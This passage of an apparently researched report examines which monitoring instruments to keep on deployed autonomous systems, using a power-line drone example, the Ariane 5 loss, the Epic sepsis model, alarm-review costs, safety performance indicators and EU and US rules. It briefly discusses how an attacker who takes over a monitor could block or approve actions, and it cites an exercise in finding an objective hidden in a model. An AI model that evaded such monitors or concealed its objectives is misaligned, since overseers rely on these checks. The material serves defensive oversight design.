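Another remedy is to run the monitor on separate hardware. According to He and Schumann, their monitor could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. This would reduce the flight computer's workload, but the chip would still add some weight and need data from the aircraft. If the monitor and the flight computer share a power supply or position sensor, one fault can mislead or disable both.

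### Ariane 5 and code with no use in flight

Retained code can cause an accident. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software that had no use after lift-off (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The software aligned the rocket's inertial reference system, which measures position and motion, while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers had left it running briefly after liftoff so that they could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its developers kept it running in flight.

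Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function tried to store a number related to that speed in a variable that could hold values only up to 32,767. The number was too large, and the error shut down the reference computer. The backup computer, which ran the same software, had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles sharply.

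The board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. This is a weak reason to remove test instruments from a drone, because an oracle that gathers evidence is useful throughout the drone's service, whereas the alignment function was no longer useful after lift-off. The rocket's software also did not learn, so the accident is not evidence about the value of monitoring a system that does.

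The inquiry also shows the danger of leaving out a check. Seven numbers in the software were at risk of this kind of error, and the developers had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they were trying to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed those values would stay within safe limits.

The comparison applies best to an old instrument on a new machine. If the power-line drone's maker moves a clearance oracle to a model that flies twice as fast, it should check every assumption in the oracle's code, including the largest speed the code can store. The maker should also ensure that a crash in the oracle cannot stop the flight software. It can run the oracle as a separate program with fixed limits on memory and processor time, and label the oracle's messages so that the flight computer cannot process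 them as measurements.

The Ariane rocket's telemetry could transmit certain failure data only from whichever reference computer failed first. Investigators recovered the other computer from the wreckage, and the data recorded in its memory helped them reconstruct the sequence of events.

### Openings for attackers

Each instrument that stores data or communicates with the outside gives an attacker another possible way in. Porter and colleagues distinguish between reading an autonomous system's records and altering them. An attacker who reads the drone's recordings could partly work out how it makes decisions, including the conditions in which it fails to recognise a mast. An attacker who can alter the recordings could corrupt the data that the maker uses to train or assess the next version.

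Some instruments can also control the machine. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built a monitor that can reject or cancel a robot's tasks. An attacker who took over its oracle could stop the robot or approve a task the monitor should have blocked. Porter and colleagues suggest that the connections used to record a system's internal data could also feed simulated data into it for training exercises. They acknowledge that this would create a route for attack and would weigh the benefits against the risk in each case.

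Monitors can also improve security. DoD notes that a run-time monitor can verify commands and provide backup control if an attacker corrupts the main software. That protection is much weaker if the same attack can reach the monitor too, which is a reason to isolate it.

The maker could isolate the drone's recorder by putting it on a separate computer with no permission to change the flight software or its settings. A one-way connection is stricter, such as an optical link with a transmitter only on the flight computer and a receiver only on the recorder. An attacker who took over the recorder could not send commands back through that link.

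The recorder could not request missing data over a one-way link, so the flight computer would have to send important records twice or add error-correcting information. Changing what the computer sends would require a separate connection, perhaps a cable that only a technician can attach on the ground. The one-way link would not keep the recordings secret, so the maker would still have to encrypt them and control who can read them.

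A monitor that has to intervene during a drone's flight needs a connection to the controls. The maker can restrict that connection to one command, such as "land", which the flight computer checks before executing. An attacker who took over the monitor could not steer the drone into a mast, but could still force it to land, possibly somewhere dangerous if the flight computer did not choose the landing site.

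## What retained instruments demand of people

Someone has to read each alarm that a retained instrument raises and judge whether anything went wrong. When faults are rare, reviewers spend most of that time checking decisions the system got right.

### Why rare faults bring mostly false alarms

Suppose a fleet of power-line drones makes 10,000 decisions a day about how to pass a mast, and ten of them are faulty. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the faulty decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones, so it raises nine real alarms and about 100 false ones. At five minutes each, the 109 alarms take about nine hours to review, more than a day's work for one person. The maker could choose a stricter setting that catches 60 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of sound decisions.

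| Setting | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% | 9.1 hours |
| Strict | 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 1.3 hours |

The loose setting catches three more faults a day but adds almost eight hours of review, or about 2.6 hours for each extra fault. That is little time to spend catching a fault that could drop a drone onto a road, but a lot if the worst result is a blurred photograph.

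As the drones improve, each alarm is less likely to be real. If the maker cuts the faults from ten a day to one, the loose setting still raises about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Five minutes is a reasonable estimate of the time it takes to handle a simple alarm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* cites data on remote symptom alerts from cancer patients, in which staff resolved 52 per cent in under five minutes and another 36 per cent in five to ten. It budgeted a quarter of a nurse's working time to sort alerts and advise patients for an alert system that was not yet in use.

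People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which is known as alarm fatigue. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework that clinicians published in 2026, warns that a tool can fire so often that it becomes background noise. It recommends tracking how many alerts staff receive, how often they override them and how long they take to act. This advice is based on experience rather than on measurements of fatigue. Hospitals have measured one alarm that caused complaints.

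### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when that estimate passes a threshold. The model monitors patients rather than another machine, but its alarms make the same kind of demand on staff.

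In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. The pause stopped correct alerts as well as false ones. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two possible explanations for the nurses' complaints. The pandemic may have changed the mix of patients and made the model less accurate, or wards may have had too few staff to answer even accurate alerts without disruption.

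*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 past hospitalisations, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) gives the period as December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. The model's area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported much better results.

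A later study of two emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cites earlier findings that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases among admitted patients at the usual thresholds, and that 12 per cent of its flags were right. At that detection rate, it would have missed about 1,800 of the roughly 2,700 hospitalisations with sepsis in the 2021 data.

If 12 per cent of flags are correct, staff evaluate about eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported a far higher estimate of 109 patients per case from the 2021 study. The gap probably comes from the counting method, since a patient can trigger many alerts during one stay, and most come too early or too late to warn of sepsis in the next few hours.

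Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. An owner comparing two published error rates for a monitor should therefore first check whether both used the same definition of a fault.

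Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model and can be tuned by each hospital to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the study that found it weak.

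Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems while the old version ran silently alongside. The new version did better at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Result for the new version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
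|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alarms. The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against relying on the score in that period. At Michigan, they made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The model caught 60 per cent of the rest, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases.

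The test's labels may also have depended on the alarms. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. The drone's maker would face the same problem if its reviewers saw the monitor's score before deciding whether a flight was unsafe.

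Many hospitals reduce alarms by silencing repeats. In the four-site study, a simulated rule that silenced a patient's alarms for eight hours after each one cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alarms were false.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a worse problem with silencing alerts. They tested the untuned version of the new model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, but 24 when they judged the model hour by hour, as staff experience it. Silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think this probably happened because patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false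 alert, which silenced the useful one.

This preprint covers one regional health system, and tuning would probably have improved the results. The mechanism would also apply to the drone. If a gust sets off an alarm at the first mast and the maker's software mutes repeat alarms for the rest of the flight, nobody hears about the badly planned approach at the tenth. Muting only repeat alarms with the same cause at the same mast would be safer.

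### Staff time and money

Hospitals have recorded the work of monitoring AI much better than its cost. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviews 12 deployments of AI in hospital documentation, scheduling and similar work. In most of them, somebody had to check or correct the output, but few of the studies measured how long this took. It also cites a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57 per cent reported operating costs and 28 per cent reported implementation costs.

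At UW Health in Wisconsin, staff used dashboards and weekly reviews to monitor software that drafts doctors' notes. After a template change, diagnosis coding accuracy fell from 79 to 35 per cent. The monitoring revealed the fall, and the hospital redesigned the template and retrained staff. Weekly reviews are easy to cut from a budget when nothing is going wrong, but without them the poor coding could have continued unnoticed. The hospital had to pay for the dashboards and also for the time people spent investigating and fixing the problem.

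Some checking takes less work than expected. In a German eye clinic, senior doctors still reviewed notes that junior colleagues had written with AI help, and a controlled comparison found that they did not make significantly more revisions. At three Taiwanese hospitals, nurses had to inspect and confirm AI-written handover notes, yet the system saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost roughly US$1,900 to US$2,500 a month to run. Wang and Wang caution that saving time saves money only if the hospital pays for less overtime, needs fewer staff or treats more patients.

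These 12 deployments were chosen deliberately, so they can't show what a typical hospital spends. The drone's maker can't copy a figure from any of them, but it could get its own by recording reviewers' hours during a trial, including time spent on false alarms and repairs.

### Labels, samples and staged review

The maker can count false alarms by reviewing the alarms that were raised. To count the faults the monitor missed, the maker also needs experts to label decisions that raised no alarm, and experts are slow and expensive. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians took a median of 9.4 minutes to extract the required facts from a patient's record by hand, and 3.6 minutes with an AI system's help. At those rates, 1,000 records would take very roughly 157 hours by hand or 60 hours with help. An expert who starts from an AI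 system's answer may accept its mistakes, so the maker should have experts label some records without seeing that answer.

With the loose setting, the fleet's monitor misses one fault a day among the roughly 9,890 decisions it does not flag. Suppose a pilot reviews 50 of these at random each day for 60 days. That takes 250 hours, and there is about a 74 per cent chance that the pilot finds no faults. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the share of unflagged decisions that are faulty, or about ten missed faults a day. The maker could then claim only that its monitor catches at least about half of the faults, although it catches 90 per cent.

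The maker can learn more from the same review hours by sampling unevenly. Suppose 500 of each day's unflagged decisions scored just below the alarm threshold, and the pilot covers 50 of those and 20 of the rest. Each fault found in the first group stands for ten, because the sample includes one decision in ten. If the pilot finds two such faults in a month, the monitor probably missed about 20 near the threshold, compared with about 270 that it caught. This method works well if missed faults tend to score close to the threshold. It works badly for the confident errors that Kang and colleagues found in video detectors, because those errors get low alarm scores and few reviews cover such decisions.

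Staged review saves time on the alarms themselves. Suppose a technician spends one minute on each of the fleet's 109 daily alarms, dismisses 80 per cent of the false ones and mistakenly dismisses 10 per cent of the real ones. A pilot then spends five minutes on each of the 28 or so that remain. Total review time falls from nine hours a day to a little over four, and only about half of that is the pilot's. However, the two stages together catch 81 per cent of faults instead of 90. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest a similar approach for sepsis, in which a bedside nurse screens patients after an alert.

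AI can take the technician's place. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* compared implanted heart monitors with and without AI that filters their alerts. In a clinic with 600 patients, the AI-equipped monitor would send 2,110 alerts a year that needed no action, compared with an average of 5,078 for the others. Reviewing these alerts would take 397 hours instead of 956 and cost $20,929 instead of $50,399. That works out to about 11 minutes per alert, twice the time assumed for the drone.

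The comparison is between different products, so AI may not account for the whole difference. Against other devices from the same manufacturer, the reduction was 51 per cent instead of 58.5. The reduction also covers only alerts that needed no action. Before calling the filter an improvement, a clinic would need to know how many genuine alerts it removed.

Error rates for AI that sorts cases can vary widely between sites. When the new Epic model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the other visits at MetroHealth and 17 per cent at Michigan. The maker should therefore measure its own sorter's error rate by having a person check a random sample of discarded alarms. If the sorter discards 80 alarms a day and a pilot checks 300 of them and finds no real faults, up to 1 per cent of the discarded alarms could still be real, which is almost one fault a day out of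 the nine that the monitor caught.

Users can also supply labels, but their reports are a poor substitute for a random sample. At a US government workshop, one participant expected people to ignore automated requests for feedback or to answer only when they were unhappy.

### Obstacles that practitioners report

That workshop was one of three that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April and May 2025. Two were small and by invitation, one for federal staff and one for outside experts, and the third was open to a larger consortium. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments, which two reviewers sorted by topic, with a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report more than 250 attendees in total, although their figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

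Many of the obstacles involve people and money. Participants said thorough monitoring was costly, especially for AI agents that carry out long tasks, and that human review of the output added to the expense. They struggled to hire experts and train existing staff. One said customers had to want monitoring, or they had no reason to pay for it. Another described waiting months for permission to run field studies. Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against and had no agreed standards for what to measure.

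Some of them also asked who was responsible for fixing a problem, and others did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found something unusual. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in hospitals, where monitoring was fragmented and undervalued. The drone's maker could name one person to receive the alarms, with the authority to ground the fleet. If an alarm goes to a shared inbox instead, each person who sees it may assume that someone else will deal with it.

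The NIST study shows that these obstacles exist, but not how common or how large they are. Its organisers worked from notes instead of recordings, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Participants talked about how people interact with the systems proportionally more often than the topic appeared in the published papers. This fits what Naveed and colleagues found, which is that researchers often overlook the difficulties practitioners face. They also found few automated tools that users could adapt to their own systems.

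### Who may see the records

A reviewer needs the drone's recordings, which may show people in their gardens. A log without images can also expose sensitive information. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an AI agent's activity may identify its user even if the log doesn't name them. Similarly, someone could use the times and positions in a flight log to work out which company hired the drone and which of that company's lines had problems.

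Developers can reduce this risk by looking only at summaries, but summaries hide details that an investigator may need. In 2025, for example, privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for faults.

The four-site sepsis study avoided sharing patients' records. Each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers combined only the results. This works when everyone agrees beforehand on the definitions and questions, but it is much less useful after an unexpected failure, when the investigator does not yet know what to ask.

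Commercial secrecy also keeps testers out, a problem Porter and colleagues reported in military systems. Researchers studying a proprietary model like Epic's depend partly on what the company chooses to tell them. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as their source for the company's own test results on the new version.

Access can decide whether an investigation succeeds. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. A buyer has the most power to demand access before signing the contract, when the maker still wants the sale.

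Some customers will refuse all data collection. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. If the customers who refuse use the system differently from those who agree, the remaining record will be biased.

Suppose a fifth of the drone fleet's flights are for coastal power companies that refuse to share recordings. The drones fail on 2 per cent of coastal flights and 0.2 per cent of inland flights. The maker's records show a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, but the fleet's true rate is 0.56 per cent, almost three times as high. Collecting more records from the inland customers would not correct this.

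The maker could ask the coastal companies to run the oracles themselves and report only the numbers of flights and failures. That would correct the overall rate without exposing any images. But the companies would have to apply the same standard as everyone else, and the maker would still need some of their recordings to find out why the drones fail more often on the coast.

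## Deciding which instruments to keep and for how long

Some customers will refuse to share recordings, but for most of the fleet the drone's maker can decide which instruments stay on. It should start with the claim each instrument supports. The clearance oracle, for example, supports the claim that the drones stay at least five metres from every mast. The maker then needs to know what failure the instrument could reveal, whether another instrument would reveal it too, what resources the instrument uses, and what evidence would justify removing it. A recorder may be worth keeping even if it supports no claim directly, because its data can explain failures that other instruments only detect.

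Two instruments can seem to overlap more than they do when they have recorded only a few faults. Suppose a probe on the motors' supply line has reported 12 real faults, and the drone's ordinary battery log also showed all 12. A log that misses 22 per cent of such faults would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing all 12, so the probe could be the only instrument that detects roughly one fault in five.

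A probe that has never raised an alarm is also hard to judge, because the motors may be sound or the probe may be broken. Before removing the probe, the maker should cause a fault deliberately and check whether the probe raises an alarm.

The more harm a fault could do, the more evidence the maker needs before removing the instrument that detects it. Suppose a probe costs $1 a flight, and a fault that only the probe can reveal costs $20,000. If a warning would prevent the whole loss, the probe pays for itself when the fault occurs more than once in 20,000 flights. By the rule of three, the maker needs about 60,000 flights without the fault to show that it is rarer than that. A record of 3,000 flights without the fault would be enough only if the fault cost no more than about $1,000.

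### Four retention policies

The simplest policy is to keep an instrument on every drone permanently. This suits instruments that use few resources and check something that could go wrong at any time. It also suits instruments that check anything affected by learning, because last year's clean record is weak evidence about a drone that has since changed its own behaviour.

If an instrument is too heavy or produces too much data to keep on every drone, the maker can keep it on part of the fleet. The maker still gets detailed records of common faults but waits longer for records of rare ones.

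A third policy is to switch an instrument on when conditions change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can undermine a claim after release, including changes to hardware, software, calibration, communication, human behaviour and the scope of the task. Any of these could be used to trigger the drone's instrument. After each change, the instrument has to run for about 3,000 missions to have a 95 per cent chance of recording a fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions. That takes a month if the fleet flies 100 missions a day, so the instrument would be on a third of the time with quarterly updates, and all the time with weekly updates or a drone that learns every night.

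This policy also depends on someone noticing the change. If the power company installs composite poles without telling anyone, nothing triggers the instrument to turn on, so it is off when the first drone misjudges one of them.

The last policy is to remove an instrument once a body of evidence specified in advance has been collected, as IDA allows for low-level oracles. If the maker doesn't specify the evidence beforehand, it can stop collecting as soon as the record looks good. It should also state what would bring the instrument back. A voltage probe may need to come back even though it seems a natural candidate for removal, since motors do not learn. If the planner learns to accelerate harder between masts, the motors will draw more current than they did while the probe was on.

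### What a tenth of the fleet would miss

Suppose a fault occurs at random once in 1,000 missions, the instrument always detects it, and each drone flies ten missions a day. Instrumenting 10 per cent of the fleet instead of all of it makes the average wait for the first detection ten times as long, but how many days that adds depends on fleet size.

| Fleet | Share with the instrument | Average wait for first detection | Wait for a 95% chance of detection |
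|---|---|---|---|
| 10 drones | All | 10 days | 30 days |
| 10 drones | 10% | 100 days | 300 days |
| 1,000 drones | All | 0.1 days | 0.3 days |
| 1,000 drones | 10% | 1 day | 3 days |

The owner of the large fleet loses less than a day on average, while the owner of the small one could wait most of a year. In both fleets, however, the fault will occur an average of nine times on drones without the instrument before a drone with the instrument records it, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will occur at least 28 times first. Those unrecorded faults are acceptable if they blur a photograph, but if they make a drone fall onto a road, every drone should carry the instrument, whatever the size of the fleet.

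The calculation also assumes that every drone is equally likely to have the fault. If one drone in a fleet of 1,000 left the factory with a badly fitted camera, a permanent selection of 100 drones has a 90 per cent chance of leaving it out, however long they fly. Drones that learn separately have the same problem, because each can develop its own faults. Moving the instruments to a different 100 drones each month would cover the whole fleet within ten months. Software that records one flight in ten on every drone would do it much faster, if all the drones have the necessary hardware.

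The maker should choose the instrumented drones at random within each type of terrain and customer, rather than ask for volunteers, who may be the most careful operators. If the instrument adds weight, the drones that carry it will also fly slightly differently from the rest.

### Four of the drone's instruments

The maker could use a different policy for each of these instruments.

| Instrument | What it is for | What it alone could show | Main cost | Policy |
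|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance oracle | To test the claim that drones stay five metres from masts | A shrinking margin on flights that still succeed | A small log, and an accurate mast map | Keep on every drone until a better measure of clearance replaces it |
| Full camera and laser recording | To explain collisions and near misses | Whether the camera captured a mast that the model missed | 360 GB a flight | Keep on 10% of drones, in rotation, and save only the seconds around alarms on the rest |
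| Log of the vision model's internal values | To test the claim that the model still works as it did when licensed | A change inside the model before its answers get worse | Processor time and storage | Switch on for 3,000 missions after an update, a new camera or a move to new terrain |
| Motor voltage probe | To test the claim that the supply stays within its limits | Brief dips that the battery log misses | Weight and wiring | Remove after 60,000 flights without a fault that only the probe detected, and refit after a new battery, a new motor or a change in flying style |

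A fleet of 1,000 drones would complete the 60,000 flights in six days, so the flights would cover only one week's weather. The maker should also require that the flights include summer heat, winter cold and heavy loads, which could take a year.

One instrument can also trigger another. For example, full recording could switch on for a drone whose clearance margin has fallen for three flights in a row, so that the recorder is running before a collision. This would miss faults that give no warning, which the rotating 10 per cent are partly there to record.

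### Indicators tied to a safety case

The claims in the table are easier to check if the maker says in advance which readings would prove them wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who helped write the standard, later refined the definition with a colleague. Their paper, *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021), defines an SPI as a metric, backed by measurements, with a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise their argument.

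The drone's dependability case might assume that the vision model reports a mast from at least 20 metres away on 999 of every 1,000 approaches. The retained instruments measure the distance each time, and the SPI compares the share of late reports with one in 1,000. If the share rises to three in 1,000 over many thousands of approaches, the assumption is wrong, even if every drone stopped in time.

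Koopman and Kane separate SPIs from other performance measures. Smooth cornering makes a car more comfortable, for example, but a measure of it is an SPI only if the safety case relies on it. An SPI also differs from a run-time monitor, because a single vehicle may be unable to do anything about a violation, and some violations appear only in the records of the whole fleet.

Their example is a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that exactly meets this budget has a 39 per cent chance of at least one incident in any 50 million kilometres, so a single incident is weak evidence that a fleet exceeds the budget. The chance of three or more over the same distance is only 1.4 per cent. A breached threshold therefore disproves an assumption about a rate only if the threshold allows for chance and the oracle behind it counts incidents correctly.

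UL 4600 also has rules about how developers use SPIs. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list them clause by clause. Developers must use leading indicators that give warning, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, and not only lagging ones, such as collisions. They must link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, the kind of record that Liu and Chen's trading system lacked. When they update the software, they must consider whether the SPIs need to change too.

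Ratiu and colleagues also found weaknesses in this approach. A claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold, as when a drone reports every mast in time but misjudges its height. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI. A warning may also come too late for anyone to respond. As a partial remedy, they propose a "meta-SPI", which counts losses that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator. If the drone's maker finds two such crashes in a year, it needs to add a new indicator or restore an instrument it has removed.

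Another difficulty is how much a clean record should raise confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r successes and s failures, they are

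belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

For the cone detector, these are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty by hand, because a large sample may still be unrepresentative.

Suppose the model misses ten of the next 20 cones. Adding these to the old counts would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6 to 95.2 per cent, because the old counts already cover 2,440 cones. Yet missing half the cones in one place probably means that something has changed. Herd and colleagues therefore propose a rule that raises confidence gradually while the SPI holds and cuts it immediately after a violation. They accept this departure from standard probability theory in order to respond faster.

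The method was tested only in simulation, where the program had a list of every cone's position. A car on a real road has no such list, so its SPI would have to rely on a substitute, such as a disagreement between camera and laser. A false alarm from that substitute would also cut confidence immediately.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) derive indicators from a safety case for an aircraft that taxis by itself, then use measurements of those indicators to revise the risk assessment.

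One test for removing an instrument, based on SPIs, is whether any of its readings could count against a claim. If none could, the licence does not depend on that instrument. This test should not be used to decide whether to keep recorders, because the full camera recording is useful mainly after a claim has failed, when the maker needs to find out why.

### What authorities require

UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law, contract or company policy requires it. Official rules vary, and some require only a log.

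| Rule or document | Force | What to record, and who does it | For how long | Log or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence guidebook, 2025 | Guidance | Developers and testers record performance and the system's internal decisions | Throughout the life cycle | Both |
| EU AI Act, logging | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems log events, and providers and users keep the logs they control | At least six months | Log |
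| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Binding, but the start date is unclear | The provider collects and analyses performance data | The system's lifetime | Judgement |
| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Binding in countries that apply it | The car logs changes of control, and the manufacturer monitors and reports critical incidents | National law decides how long logs stay available | Both |
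| US medical device reporting | Binding | The manufacturer reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | Judgement of each incident |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Guidance | The manufacturer plans how to monitor performance | As the plan provides | Judgement |

The US Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook comes closest to IDA's proposal. It recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what a system perceives and how it reaches decisions, both in testing and in operation. These records are meant to distinguish coding errors, unsuitable algorithms, inadequate training data and faulty sensors. For systems already in service, the guidebook recommends telemetry, user feedback, realistic test scenarios and teams that try to make the system fail. But it is explicitly "not a directive", so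 a programme can decline to do any of this. The department's 2024 manual on operational testing is stricter because it requires testers of AI-enabled systems to plan monitoring.

In the EU, the AI Act applies most of its technical duties to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support later monitoring. They do not have to include a judgment of whether each event was acceptable, so a log could accurately record 300 flights past a mast without showing which came too close.

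Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, which reproduces the text. The guide *Record keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system. These organisations must also report serious incidents to the provider first.

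Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to set up a monitoring system that will "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance. This lets the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, so somebody has to judge the data. The Act does not prescribe a particular oracle (a means of deciding whether an output is correct), and the effort should be proportionate to the risk.

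The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging and storage duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The postponement covers the three sections of the Act that contain the classification rules and the technical duties. Article 72, which requires post-market monitoring, is in a different chapter, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026, even for AI in products such as medical devices. But the postponed classification rules define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could reasonably ask how it can owe this duty before the law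 classes any system as high-risk.

There is also an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are exempt unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption is hard to apply to machines that learn in use, because a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a year of learning counts as a design change.

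Most of the Act's direct duties probably wouldn't apply to the power-line drone. The Act leaves aircraft, cars and, since the Omnibus, machinery mainly to sector laws, and EU aviation law covers unmanned aircraft. Under the Omnibus, these sector laws will in due course incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Those articles cover logging but not the six-month storage rule or post-market monitoring. Unless aviation rules add those duties, the drone's maker might have to build a logger but not analyse what it records.

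UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a lane. The car must log when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents, look for gaps in safety, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. Someone therefore has to judge the system's behaviour, but only after an incident or when a safety gap is suspected. The United States does not apply this regulation. UN negotiators also prepared a broader regulation on automated driving systems for a vote in June 2026. In-service monitoring and reporting are among its main parts.

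US medical device rules also rely on reports of incidents. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. These reports provide little evidence about a model that becomes less accurate without anyone noticing. If software that detects strokes starts to miss one in five instead of one in ten, each missed stroke may look like an ordinary error, and the hospital may never connect it with the software.

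The FDA can order studies of certain devices after release, normally for up to three years. It can also make monitoring part of an approved plan for future changes. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices describe how they will monitor performance. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure such devices in real use, including what should trigger closer evaluation. Neither document requires manufacturers to keep an oracle running.

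### Whether retention should be mandatory

The need to compare operators is a strong reason to require them to keep some instruments. Waymo's competitors, for example, can keep their mileage private, and a company with poor results has the most to gain from not measuring them. Requiring all operators to count missions and failures by the same definitions would burden them little and let an authority compare fleets.

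Requiring companies to keep records also helps establish who was responsible for a mistake. Federal investigators could tell that a remote worker had given a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus because the messages between the worker and the car had been kept. A company that is free to delete such messages can destroy evidence of its mistakes, deliberately or not.

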